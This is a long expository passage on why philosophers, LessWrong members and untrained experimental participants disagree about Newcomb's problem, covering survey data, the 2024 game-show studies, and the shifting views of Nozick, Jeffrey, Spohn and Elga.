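Among LessWrong survey respondents who chose a side, 90 per cent took one box. If the site's members had started with the same opinions as the philosophy undergraduates of 2009, selection alone could explain this only if one-boxers were about eight times as likely as two-boxers to join the site and answer the survey. Persuasion alone could explain it only if 79 per cent of the two-boxers had changed their minds. Gardner's readers may be a fairer starting point, since they too were people outside philosophy who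 liked puzzles. They favoured one box by 2.4 to one, so one-boxers would have to be only about four times as likely to join and answer. All these figures are larger than the corresponding ones for specialists, so anyone who attributes the majority among decision theorists to training or selection should suspect the same cause even more on LessWrong.

One member of the site said that people there take one box simply because Yudkowsky, its founder, promotes one-boxing. Another thought that the site might attract people who already favoured one-boxing, or that members might copy a high-status writer, but also that they might have read better arguments. Nearly all the posts about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, as in a one-sided syllabus.

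The member who published the comparison with philosophers wondered whether people were hedging. Someone who gives EDT only a 10 per cent chance of being the correct theory might reason that one-boxing gains $979,000 if EDT is correct and loses $1,000 if CDT is:

0.1 × $979,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $97,000

This assumes that one can compare amounts of money across rival theories, which is controversial. In any case, hedging does not seem to be the main explanation. In a poll on the site, most respondents said they were at least 99 per cent confident in one-boxing, and 77 per cent said they were at least 80 per cent confident.

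Among philosophers, atheists and physicalists tend to take two boxes. LessWrong's members are also mostly atheists and physicalists, but they tend to take one. Several said they did so because they regard themselves as predictable physical systems.

Each side has an unflattering account of the other. The contributor who compared the fields called decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about the boxes, and he ranked fields partly by how rarely their members took two. That ranking is useless as evidence for one-boxing because it assumes that one-boxing is correct. Another member more kindly thought philosophers had been unlucky, because the first convincing technical theory recommended taking two boxes and the theory needed to justify taking one was harder to construct. He expected that a good enough explanation might convert many of them.

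Yudkowsky and Soares published their exposition of FDT in 2017, and in the 2020 survey specialists at comparable departments still favoured two boxes by 16 to 5. But Levinstein and Soares's article came out that same year, so the survey was too early to show the effect of a paper in a major journal.

### How to test for incentives

The most useful study would follow graduate students from before their first course in decision theory until several years after they finish, including those who leave philosophy. It could be quite small, because among 30 one-boxers who went on to specialise, about 13 would switch to two boxes on the persuasion-only account and none would on the selection-only account. Comparing students of one-boxing and two-boxing teachers would help show whether the arguments or the teachers had changed their minds.

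An editor could test whether referees favor their own theory by sending out two versions of a paper that differ only in which theory a new counterexample is supposed to refute. If two-boxers recommended rejection more often when the target was CDT, and one-boxers when it was EDT, referees' opinions would be affecting what gets published. A citation study could check whether there are separate schools that rarely cite each other, and whether papers with new cases are cited more than papers that try to reconcile the two theories. Citation counts alone would not show that authors chose their topics to get cited.

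Another approach is to ask people whose work penalises mistakes about prediction how many boxes they would take. Computer scientists have studied programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. A program that always betrays its opponent does badly against programs that cooperate only if the opponent's code shows it will cooperate in return. People who design such programs have a practical reason to think about how others will predict their choices, and if they overwhelmingly favoured one box, that would suggest incentives matter. The closest group in the 2020 survey is philosophers of computing and information, who study such questions but need not write programs. Of the 18 who answered, nine took two boxes and four took one.

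## Experiments on people without training in philosophy

If studying decision theory created the disagreement about Newcomb's problem, people who have never studied it should mostly agree. If people disagree because they imagine different predictors, their answers should change when an experimenter describes the predictor in more detail. Controlled experiments can test both ideas, but researchers have run only a few.

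### The experiments of 1979 and 1992

K. R. MacCrimmon and S. Larsson ran the first controlled experiment in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. If people were evenly divided, fewer than one in a thousand samples of this size would be so lopsided. But Greene, Latham and colleagues argue in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (2024) that the participants may have thought their choice could influence the earlier forecast. Anyone who believed this had a causal reason to take one box, so the result does not show that people follow EDT.

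In 1992, Shafir and Tversky tried to rule out this belief by telling 40 people that a computer program had made the forecast using an existing database. This time 26 people (65 per cent) took one box and 14 took both. If the population were evenly divided, a sample of 40 would split at least this unevenly about one time in twelve. The experiment is therefore better evidence that untrained people disagree than that most of them favour one box.

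In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky interpret one-boxing as a failure to think through each possible state of the world. They had found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where people cooperated more often when they did not know the other player's choice. Many one-boxers would likewise take both boxes if they could see inside the opaque one. Shafir and Tversky attribute this to quasi-magical thinking, which does not require believing that the choice affects the contents.

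Their diagnosis assumes that one-boxing is a mistake. Ahmed also denies that his choice affects the contents of the boxes, but he takes one box for reasons he can state. An experimenter would have to ask participants about more than their choice to distinguish those who reason like him from those who think quasi-magically.

### Opposite majorities in two similar studies

Preston Greene, who had earlier defended one-boxing, co-wrote the 2024 paper. He and his colleagues ran two studies of adults in the United States, using a game-show version of Joyce's story about the psychologist. A host offers the player $1,000. A machine has already put $1,000,000 in the player's bank account if it predicted that the player would refuse the offer, and it has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and accepting it to two-boxing.

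| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment site | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| How the machine predicts | Not stated | From information collected before the show |
| Outcomes in the comprehension questions | The two in which the machine is right | All four |
| People who took part | 343 | 320 |
| People excluded | 244 (71%) | 228 (71%) |
| One box | 84 of 99 (84.8%) | 31 of 92 (33.7%) |
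| Two boxes | 15 of 99 (15.2%) | 61 of 92 (66.3%) |

One-boxing fell by 51 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points, so chance alone cannot explain the drop.

Greene and colleagues give two accounts of what changed people's answers. In the abstract, they credit the added sentence about how the machine predicts, which makes it harder to suppose that the choice causes the forecast. In the discussion, they emphasize the comprehension questions more. Shafir and Tversky had also described a predictor that used existing data, and most of their participants still took one box.

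The first study asked only what players would get if the machine was right, which is $1,000,000 for refusing and $1,000 for accepting. Thinking about these two outcomes may have encouraged people to refuse. The second study also asked what players would get if the machine was wrong, which is nothing for refusing and $1,001,000 for accepting. These questions remind people that the million is either in the account or not, whatever they do now.

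Greene and colleagues suspect that people unconsciously follow a rule of thumb that two very strongly correlated things are causally connected. The extra questions may have weakened its influence. If this is right, many one-boxers are reasoning causally but tacitly assuming that their choice affects the money.

The philosopher Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that a slight suspicion of influence would be enough. Let c be the probability a player gives to the idea that the choice determines what is in the opaque box. If it does, one-boxing gains $999,000, and if it does not, one-boxing loses $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box when

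c × $999,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

which simplifies to c > 0.001. Few people could be more than 99.9 per cent sure that they had understood such a strange story correctly.

Ninan also argued that one-boxers cannot be following the evidence as such, because people are no longer inclined to do so in medical cases like that of the smoking gene. Some people may still follow the evidence in such cases. In 1984 George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found that people taking a medical test chose actions associated with a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although those actions could not affect their health. But the four experiments in Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* suggest that people usually choose by thinking about what causes what.

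### Why the cause of the reversal is uncertain

The second study changed the description, the questions and the recruitment site at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The payment also rose from $1 to $1.50. To separate the three main changes, researchers would need eight groups, one for each combination, with at least the description and the questions assigned at random.

The exclusions are another difficulty. Greene and colleagues left out anyone who failed an attention check or got a comprehension question wrong, even if the question was about an unrelated story that all the participants read. Screening is reasonable because the puzzle is easy to misunderstand, but the two studies screened people differently. To stay in the second study, participants had to work out what would happen if the machine made a mistake. People who found that hard to imagine may have been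 especially likely to take one box.

Counting the excluded people could change the results substantially. Two-boxers would make up 19 per cent of everyone in the second study if all 228 excluded people favoured one box, and 90 per cent if they all favoured two. In the first study, the range would be 4 to 76 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but the ranges overlap so much that different screening could explain some of the reversal.

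The manuscript's list of comprehension questions repeats the one about ending up with $1,001,000 and omits the one about a two-boxer whom the machine predicted correctly. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but if participants saw that list, it drew their attention to the best result of two-boxing and away from the usual one.

### Good news and good effects

Joyce distinguished two ways of valuing an act in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). An act's auspiciousness is how good it would be to learn that one had done it, and its efficacy is how good one can expect its effects to be. Richard Jeffrey had seen no practical difference between them for someone making a decision, because that person "makes the news". Joyce considers the difference essential in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is better news and two-boxing has better effects. He thinks people feel torn because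 they are aware of both, and that they should choose by efficacy.

A two-boxer who thinks like Joyce should therefore hope to have taken one box. To test this, Greene and colleagues asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made.

| Participants | Prefer to learn they took one box | Prefer to learn they took two |
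|---|---|---|
| First study, one-boxers (84) | 76 | 8 |
| First study, two-boxers (15) | 6 | 9 |
| Second study, one-boxers (31) | 30 | 1 |
| Second study, two-boxers (61) | 5 | 56 |

Only 11 of the 76 two-boxers in the two studies gave the answer we would expect from Joyce's account. Most untrained two-boxers apparently take both boxes for some reason other than a distinction between good news and good effects.

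Greene and colleagues also suggest that people are unable to make this distinction, but that goes too far. Participants had just made their choice, so they may have wanted to seem consistent, or may have thought they were being asked whether they still approved of it.

Many two-boxers may also have doubted that the predictor could forecast their choice. If the forecast had nothing to do with the choice, accepting the $1,000 would indicate an extra $1,000 and no smaller chance of the million. EDT would then recommend two boxes as well, so the 56 people in the last row need not be causal reasoners. The questions in the second study may have encouraged such doubts by describing mistakes by a machine that had supposedly never made one. Researchers could check by asking participants how likely they were to have the million. A two-boxer like Lewis would say it was very unlikely.

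The same two studies tested whether two-boxers care less about the past. Many people prefer pain to be in the past and pleasure to be in the future, which psychologists call future bias. Two-boxers might be expected to show more of this bias, because they treat the contents of the box as settled and therefore irrelevant. Participants imagined forgetting whether they had already taken a pill that caused either pain or pleasure, and said whether they would rather learn that they had or that they had not. Across both studies, 29 of the 76 two-boxers (38 per cent) were future-biased, compared with 43 of the 115 one-boxers (37 per cent). Two-boxing therefore does not seem to come from a general indifference to the past.

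### Conflicting intuitions in the same person

These experiments record which option people chose, but someone who takes one box may still feel drawn to taking both. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) argues that many lasting philosophical disputes arise mainly from such conflicts within each person, and less from differences between people. His paper does not discuss Newcomb's problem, so applying his idea here extends it.

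Some of Knobe's evidence comes from studies that let people agree with both sides. In a study of free will, Oisín Deery and colleagues gave participants separate statements for and against the view that acting on your own values is enough to make you the ultimate source of your decisions. Most participants agreed with both kinds. Vilius Dranseika asked about a ship whose owner gradually replaces every plank, and about a second ship built from the old planks. When participants could say that it made sense to call each ship the original, most did. Knobe describes the evidence for his hypothesis as moderate.

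Two newer studies by Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen covered fifteen thought experiments. The abstract appears in *Talk* (Bauer 2026), an announcement on the Experimental Philosophy Blog. In one study participants reported whether they felt conflicted, and in the other the researchers tracked participants' mouse movements as they answered. People felt more conflicted when the answer they rejected was a popular one. If Newcomb's problem follows this pattern, one-boxers should feel more conflicted in a group of mostly two-boxers than in a group of mostly one-boxers.

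*Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* used people's mouse movements to predict their choices in Newcomb's problem with 73 per cent accuracy before they made them. If the method was equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT would recommend taking one box when the predictor uses it. However, the predictions do not show whether participants felt drawn to the option they rejected.

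If people feel drawn to both arguments, that would explain why a small change in presentation, such as adding a question about what happens when the machine is wrong, might reverse a majority. It would also fit Nozick's later view, which gave weight to both arguments.

Feeling drawn to both answers might even help to explain the specialists' choices. Knobe discusses cases in which someone violates a rule's wording but not its purpose, and people have to decide whether the rule was broken. People with legal training are more likely than others to go by the wording. He suggests that both groups have the same two intuitions but choose differently between them. Decision theorists may likewise feel drawn to both answers and have learned to trust the argument for taking two boxes.

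Nobody has directly tested whether people agree with both answers to Newcomb's problem. Researchers could ask people to rate "you should take one box" and "you should take both" separately, as Deery and colleagues did with statements about free will. If most people agreed with both, the percentages who chose each option would matter less, because they would mostly show how people resolved the conflict after a moment's thought.

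### Consequences for the rival explanations

Training did not create the disagreement, since people without it were also divided in every experiment. It could still explain why specialists lean towards two boxes, but the second 2024 study suggests another possibility. Its participants favoured two boxes by 66 to 34 per cent, much closer to the specialists of 2020 than to the participants in the first study. Specialists have to work through all four outcomes early in their studies, and perhaps anyone who does so becomes more inclined to take both boxes. That inclination would come from thinking about the problem and need not depend on who taught them.

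The explanation from missing details has some support, because a fuller description may have contributed to the reversal. But a third of the participants still took one box after reading that description and showing that they understood the payoffs. The results also fit the explanation from different views of control, especially if one-boxers tacitly assume that their choice affects the money, but the experiments do not show that one-boxers in general assume this.

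The 2024 studies count against the explanation that people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they mean different things by "rational". Participants answered the question "What do you do?", so their disagreement could not have been about what "rational" means. None of the experiments tested whether one-boxers were judging dispositions instead of acts.

The fact that people's answers depend so much on presentation does not show that the problem has no correct answer. People also answer probability puzzles differently depending on the wording, and those puzzles do have correct answers. But the reversal does undermine any attempt to support EDT by claiming that most people naturally take one box. Causal theorists should be equally cautious about the two-boxing majority in the second study, because so few people in that majority answered the question about news as Joyce would.

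## Decision theorists who changed their minds

Specialists who change their minds about Newcomb's problem after years of work usually publish their reasons. Experiments don't show what would change participants' minds, because each participant answers only once. Only a few specialists' changes of mind are well known, and these probably overrepresent people with a new theory, because a philosopher who adopts a colleague's view has nothing new to publish.

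### The same people in 2009 and 2020

The balance of opinion barely changed among philosophers who answered both surveys. PhilPeople's percentages fit a group of 337 people, which would make the numbers:

| Same people | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 78 | 73 |
| Two boxes | 118 | 113 |
| Other | 141 | 151 |

Each side lost about five people, and the swing between them was zero. On most questions the same group moved by less than two points. Its largest swing was 5.9 points, on the trolley problem, towards letting the trolley kill five people instead of diverting it to kill one.

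These totals would look the same if 15 people had gone from one box to two and 15 others had gone the other way.

### Nozick's weighted sum

In 1969 Nozick favoured taking both boxes. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he proposed that people should give some weight to each of the two original arguments. In its simplest form, his measure of an act's "decision value" is

DV(A) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

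V is the evidential value of the act, U is its causal value, and w is the weight on the evidential side. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 times in 100 and the visible box holds x dollars. V is then $990,000 for one box and $10,000 + x for two, so one box is ahead by $980,000 − x. U puts two boxes ahead by x. One-boxing has the higher decision value when

w × (980,000 − x) > (1 − w) × x

which simplifies to w > x / 980,000.

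| Sum in the visible box | Evidential weight needed to favour one box |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $900,000 | 92% |

With the usual prizes, then, almost any weight on the evidential side is enough for one box.

Nozick's reason was that people's judgements change with the amount in the visible box. Many people who would take one box when the visible box holds $1,000 would take both if it held $900,000, and many who would take both would take only one if it held $1. Neither theory predicts both shifts, because at this accuracy EDT recommends one box until the visible sum reaches $980,000, while CDT recommends both boxes even for a dollar. Someone who gave the two arguments equal weight would switch to both boxes at $490,000. Nozick thought the weights reflected the legitimate force of both arguments, not just doubt about which theory was correct.

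However, doubts about the story could produce the same shifts. An evidential theorist who privately thinks the predictor is right only 94 per cent of the time will take both boxes once the visible sum passes $880,000. By Ninan's reasoning about slight suspicions, a causal theorist will take one box if the probability that the choice determines the contents is greater than the visible sum divided by $1,000,000, which is almost the same as Nozick's rule. An experimenter who varied the sums therefore could not tell whether people were weighing two principles or doubting what they had been told.

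Nozick also added a third term for what an act symbolises. He thought that an act that stands for something a person values takes on some of that value, even if it does nothing to bring the thing about. This would apply to Asimov, who took both boxes to show his support for free will.

The weighted sum gives an awkward result for Susan, the smoker whose gene causes both smoking and cancer. On the numbers used earlier, abstaining is ahead by 490 on the evidential side and smoking is ahead by 10 on the causal side, so the sum favours abstaining whenever the evidential weight is above 2 per cent. In 1969 Nozick had called this kind of reasoning "perfectly wild". To avoid the result, he would have to put almost no weight on the evidential side or deny that Susan's choice is evidence about her genes.

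### Eells and the tickle defence

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells applied the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem, arguing that evidential decision theorists could take both boxes without giving up their theory. As Wolfgang Spohn explains in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Eells assumed that some unknown factor influences both the forecast and the player's decision. Players who know their own beliefs, desires and intentions would learn nothing more about that factor from their choice. The choice would then be no evidence about the forecast, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

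Richard Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* contains a smoking example that shows how much self-knowledge this takes. In the example, smoking is harmless, but 30 per cent of people have a bad version of a gene. Of those people, 90 per cent smoke and 20 per cent get cancer. Of everyone else, 50 per cent smoke and 1 per cent get cancer.

| What the smoker knows | Cancer risk given smoking | Cancer risk given quitting | What EDT recommends |
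|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the gene | 9.3% | 2.5% | Quit, by 1.8 |
| Has the bad version | 20% | 20% | Smoke, by 4.2 |
| Has the good version | 1% | 1% | Smoke, by 4.96 |

The last column is in units of Jeffrey's desirability scale. If a smoker could tell from her craving (the "tickle") which version she had, EDT would permit her to smoke. But if she is only 90 per cent confident that she has the bad version, her risk is still 18.9 per cent given smoking and 13.2 per cent given quitting, and quitting is better by about 1.2. On these numbers, she has to be about 93 per cent sure before smoking is better. The tickle defence therefore works for people who know themselves very well, and an evidential theorist who doubts that Newcomb players know themselves that well can still take one box.

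### Jeffrey's changes of mind

Jeffrey, who founded EDT in 1965, changed his mind more than once. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the best choice is not always the one his formula ranks highest. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he added a test of whether an act is ratifiable. Informally, an act is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming one has decided on it.

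The test separates deciding from doing, since a person can decide on one box and then grab both. Suppose that the predictor forecasts the decision correctly 99 times in 100:

| Decision reached | Chance that the opaque box is full | Value of then taking one | Value of then taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing is not ratifiable, because someone who has decided on one box would do better to take both. Two-boxing is ratifiable, so Jeffrey could now recommend it without using the word "cause".

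But the table assumes that the forecast depends on the player's decision, not on which boxes the player then takes. If the predictor could also foresee slips, a player who decided on one box and then grabbed both would probably find the opaque box empty, and one-boxing would pass the ratifiability test. Jeffrey came to regard ratifiability as problematic.

In *Decision*, he suggests instead that Newcomb problems "seem ill posed as decision problems", because the player has too much information. Let A be taking one box and B be the opaque box being full. If the player knows how likely B is given each choice, and also how likely A is given a full box, the odds of A follow:

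P(A) / P(not A) = P(A | B) × P(B | not A) / [P(not A | B) × P(B | A)]

Suppose that the box is full for 99 per cent of one-boxers and 1 per cent of two-boxers, and that 90 per cent of full boxes go to one-boxers. The formula gives odds of 1 to 11 for taking one box, so the player must already think there is a one in twelve chance of doing so. Jeffrey thinks that in a real decision this probability has to be free to move towards 0 or 1 as the person makes up their mind. A smoker who believes in the gene is finding out what she has already decided more than she is deciding. Jeffrey admits that this may be equally true of ordinary deliberation.

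This objection does not clearly apply to the usual story. Players know how accurate the predictor is about people who take one box and people who take two, but not what share of full boxes go to one-boxers. They can hold the accuracy fixed while they deliberate and let that share vary. Jeffrey also proposes that people see an act as promoting a result when the act makes the result more likely and the probability of the result given each option stays constant throughout deliberation. By this standard, players who hold the accuracy fixed see their choice as promoting the million, and under his original formula they should take one box.

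Jeffrey nearly abandoned his 1965 formula because of Newcomb's problem. He eventually kept it, concluding that it is adequate for all genuine decisions once Newcomb problems are excluded.

### Spohn's move to one box

Spohn developed his own version of CDT in 1976 and says he was an "ardent two-boxer" from then on. He accepted the usual answer to "why ain'cha rich?", but it came to sound self-pitying to him. He now thinks it "must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". He first presented his case for one-boxing in 2003 but still considers himself a causal theorist.

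His argument is easier to follow in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this now, it seems you cannot sincerely intend to.

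Spohn replies that the scientist is asking for a decision before midnight, and that this decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of illness, so CDT recommends it. Spohn takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so the person drinks the toxin the next day.

Spohn treats the boxes the same way. The player's decision causes both the forecast and the choice, so CDT recommends deciding on one box. In Eells's account, an unknown factor caused the decision, so self-knowledge could remove the link between choice and forecast. If the decision itself influences the forecast, knowing what one has decided does not remove the link. Spohn still advises people with the smoking gene to smoke, but he would advise against even wanting to smoke if the desire caused cancer by a route other than smoking.

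Spohn's account faces a difficulty because players usually hear about the game only after the forecast. He suggests that they were already committed to a choice and discover this by deliberating. Similarly, most people have never asked themselves whether there are polar bears in Africa, but they already have a settled answer. He concedes that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they already held and reach a quite different conclusion. Spohn's own change of mind supports the objection, since a predictor who examined him in 1990 would have had good reason to forecast two-boxing.

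### Elga's confession

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) gives his proof that sensible bets on deterministic laws conflict with two-boxing. The proof uses two cases based on Ahmed's to show that three claims Elga finds attractive cannot all be true. Let D be the statement that certain deterministic laws hold. A person thinks D is probably true and can raise a hand or keep it down.

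In one case, a person raises a hand to affirm D, a proposition that states laws of nature, or keeps it down to deny D, and cares only about being right. It seems obvious that the person should raise it. In another case, the person greatly wants H to be true but slightly prefers to keep the hand down. H says that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws in D, implies that the hand goes up now. Nobody can influence the state of the world in 1900, so the argument for taking both boxes is equally an argument for keeping the hand down.

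Elga's third claim is that some correct theory values each act by averaging over its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are on the supposition that the person does it. EDT and the best-known versions of CDT all have this form, though they understand the supposition differently. Write P↑ for the probabilities supposing that the hand goes up and P↓ for those supposing that it stays down. The contradiction takes three steps:

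- If the hand goes up and D is true, H must be true, so P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H).
- Keeping the hand down must be better however small the preference for it, so P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H).
- If the hand stays down and H is true, D must be false, so P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D).

Together these give P↑(D) ≤ P↓(not D), so affirming D is no more likely to be right than denying it. But the first case required it to be more likely.

A causal theorist could say that the choice influences which laws hold, or could keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. They could also use different kinds of supposition for different decisions, but then the theory needs a rule for when to use each. Elga thinks each option is viable but has its own problems. He doesn't choose one and wishes he didn't have to, but he still calls himself a causal decision theorist. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) has since defended causal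 decision theory by rejecting Elga's assumption that a causal theorist must use the causal kind of supposition, starting from the same beliefs, in both cases.

### Which way the changes run

Philosophers can change their theory and their answer to Newcomb's problem separately:

| | Theory | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | From causal dominance to a weighted sum | From two boxes to one, unless w is tiny or the visible sum is large |
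| Jeffrey | EDT, then EDT with ratifiability, then EDT for genuine decisions only | From one box to two, then to doubting that it is a decision |
| Spohn | CDT throughout, with a new account of when people decide | From two boxes to one |

None of the three adopted the other side's theory, and neither did Horgan when he moved from defending one-boxing to calling the debate a stalemate. Two of these four philosophers switched from two-boxing to one-boxing, but that is weak evidence for one-boxing. Two-boxers outnumber one-boxers among specialists by about seven to two, so we would expect most converts to be former two-boxers even if both sides were equally likely to change their minds.

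All four argued for their new views, though not all of the arguments were new. Lewis had answered the taunt more than twenty years before it moved Spohn, who had long accepted that kind of answer. Spohn's change of mind fits Nozick's view that people feel the pull of both answers and that the balance between them can shift. It is harder to explain if specialists disagree mainly because some have not heard the best arguments.

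We would expect Spohn's change if the dispute were about control. He came to believe that the player's decision influences the forecast, and he changed his answer accordingly. Nozick, however, gave weight to the evidence without coming to believe that the choice affects what is in the box. Jeffrey's last position is best explained by the view that the problem is badly specified, since he objected to what the story tells the player. If the dispute were about the word "rational", we might expect converts to say they had been using it in another sense, but none of these philosophers gives that reason.

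If Newcomb's problem had no correct answer, people who thought about it for long enough might stop choosing a side. Jeffrey did, and in the survey comparison the "other" column gained about ten people. That column also includes people who skipped the question, so the gain may be unrelated to doubts about the problem.

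## Comparison with other long disputes in philosophy

Among philosophers who answered both PhilPapers surveys, opinion hardly shifted on Newcomb's problem or on most other questions. The lack of agreement after more than fifty years may need no special explanation, because philosophers disagree about most things for at least that long.

### How unusual the split is

David Chalmers lists the results of the 2009 survey in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). Twenty-one of the survey's 30 questions offered two answers. The table covers six of them and counts only the faculty members who chose one of the two answers.

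| Question | Leading answer | Share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|
| God | Atheism | 83% |
| Laws of nature | Non-Humean | 70% |
| Mind | Physicalism | 68% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | 60% |
| Teletransporter | Survival | 54% |
| Abstract objects | Platonism | 51% |

Of the 21 questions, six divided philosophers more evenly than Newcomb's problem and 14 less evenly. A 60–40 split is therefore ordinary for philosophy.

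Chalmers's main claim is that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy". He defines convergence over a period as the increase in agreement on the answer that is most popular at the end of it, and calls it large if it matches what mathematics and the natural sciences achieved in the same time. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900, and partly solved seven. Philosophers have reached far less agreement on the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

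By this measure, philosophers have barely converged on Newcomb's problem. Among those at comparable departments who chose a side, the share who favored two-boxing rose by only about one percentage point between 2009 and 2020. That small increase moves philosophers closer to the truth only if two-boxing is correct.

Chalmers's examples of big questions in philosophy are the relation of mind to body, free will, the existence of God, the principles of morality and how we know about the external world. He thinks philosophers have often agreed on smaller questions. Newcomb's problem, with its two answers and exact payoffs, looks like a smaller question. Experts probably still disagree about it because the answer depends on a big one, namely what makes an act rational.

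Chalmers traces the lack of agreement to the premises of philosophical arguments. Mathematicians start from axioms that their colleagues accept, and experimenters start from observations, but philosophers who dislike a conclusion can usually reject a premise without giving up much. They learn which further claims they need to keep their view, so they still disagree after the argument, but in a more sophisticated way.

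This describes the debate about Newcomb's problem well. Evidential theorists answered the smoking gene case with the tickle defence, and causal theorists have several replies to Ahmed's bets on the past. Each side also rejects the other's main premise, and no observation or theorem shows that either is wrong to do so.

Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations, including anti-realism, verbal disputes and sociological causes. He thinks that all of them may be partly right, but that they do not yet explain why philosophical questions are so hard to settle. The explanation most popular among philosophers is that a question moves to a new discipline once somebody finds a method for settling it. Part of Newcomb's problem has moved to statistics. Statisticians can now define exactly the two averages that separate EDT from CDT, but philosophers still argue about which one should guide a choice.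 As Chalmers objects, this does not explain why the remaining question is so hard.

### What decision theorists have gained since 1969

When Nozick published the problem, he had two conflicting principles and no worked-out causal theory to compare with Jeffrey's. Decision theorists now have:

- exact formulas for EDT and CDT, and newer rivals such as FDT
- a good knowledge of where the theories diverge, as EDT and FDT do when the boxes are transparent
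- troubling cases for every theory, such as the bets on deterministic laws for CDT, the blindfold for EDT and the blackmailer's letter for FDT

They also agree, for instance, that dominance does not justify a student's refusal to study, and that a predictor's overall success rate is not enough to work out the expected values. One of Chalmers's examples of a settled smaller question, from the same period, is Lewis's proof that the probability of a conditional cannot in general equal the corresponding conditional probability. If the two were always equal, Gibbard and Harper's formula would give the same values as Jeffrey's.

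Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, would count none of this as progress. He claims that philosophy is exactly the same today as it was 3,000 years ago, apart from some modernising. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, fainting in the physics lecture but raising his hand to correct the professor in the metaphysics class.

Aristotle would probably recognize some of the reasoning about Newcomb's problem, though the formulas would baffle him because he had no theory of probability. He wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody deliberates about the past, and two-boxers think in much the same way about the opaque box, whose contents are already settled. Ancient philosophers also knew the "idle argument", according to which a sick man need not call a doctor because fate has already settled whether he will recover. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied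 that fate may have settled that the man will recover by calling a doctor.

When people point to new concepts, Dietrich asks where the true theories are, or at least the widely accepted ones. He says that scientists seldom persuade their opponents either, but that the next generation comes to accept a good scientific theory. Philosophers' ages are not strongly linked to their answers to Newcomb's problem, which suggests that no theory of choice has gained acceptance in this way. Still, Dietrich's standard is too strict, because it doesn't count finding out that a popular argument fails as progress.

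Daniel Stoljar argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have solved many old problems and then given the old names to new ones. Descartes, for example, argued that the mind could not be material, but he took matter to be nothing more than extension in space. Later philosophers and scientists rejected that view of matter, so his argument no longer gives us a reason to deny that the mind is material. Stoljar thinks the "mind-body problem" people discuss today is a different problem on the same topic.

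In his view, philosophical problems often consist of three claims that cannot all be true, one of which sets a limit on what can be true or what we can know or reasonably believe. His examples do not include Newcomb's problem, but we can put it in a similar form:

1. The only reasons for an act are the results that it can be expected to bring about.
2. Taking one box does not bring it about that the million is there.
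3. The high probability of the million given one-boxing is a reason to take one box.

Lewis rejects the third claim, Ahmed the first and Price the second. In both of Stoljar's main examples, philosophers solved the problem by giving up the limit, which here would mean rejecting the first claim, as Ahmed does. This supports one-boxing only weakly, because some limits are correct and a causal theorist can remove the conflict just as well by rejecting the third claim.

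Stoljar's point about successors fits part of the debate. In 1969 nobody had shown that a general theory of expected value could recommend two boxes, but Gibbard, Harper and Lewis later did. Elga's question, whether such a theory can also handle bets on deterministic laws, is a successor to theirs. But the question of whether to take one box or two has not changed since 1969. Stoljar admits that a successor identical to the original would be a problem for his optimism. One such case does not refute him, because he claims only that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their problems. A reply to him, also called *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, points to controversies about the mind that have remained essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century.

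Applied to decision theory, the three accounts give these results:

| Since 1969 | Chalmers | Dietrich | Stoljar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact theories | Progress in understanding | Modernisation only | Progress, if they give better explanations |
| Known points of divergence | Progress on smaller questions | No progress | Progress, for the same reason |
| Troubling cases for every theory | Progress where they eliminate a version of a theory | No progress | Progress where they lead people to give up a false claim |
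| The choice between one box and two | No large convergence | No progress | Still unsolved |

LSE's *Are philosophers absurd* suggests that progress might also happen within groups smaller than the whole profession. Causal theorists, for example, agree on taking both boxes and have spent more than forty years improving their theory. Evidential theorists have done the same with theirs. However, if there is a correct answer, at least one of these groups has spent that time defending a wrong answer.

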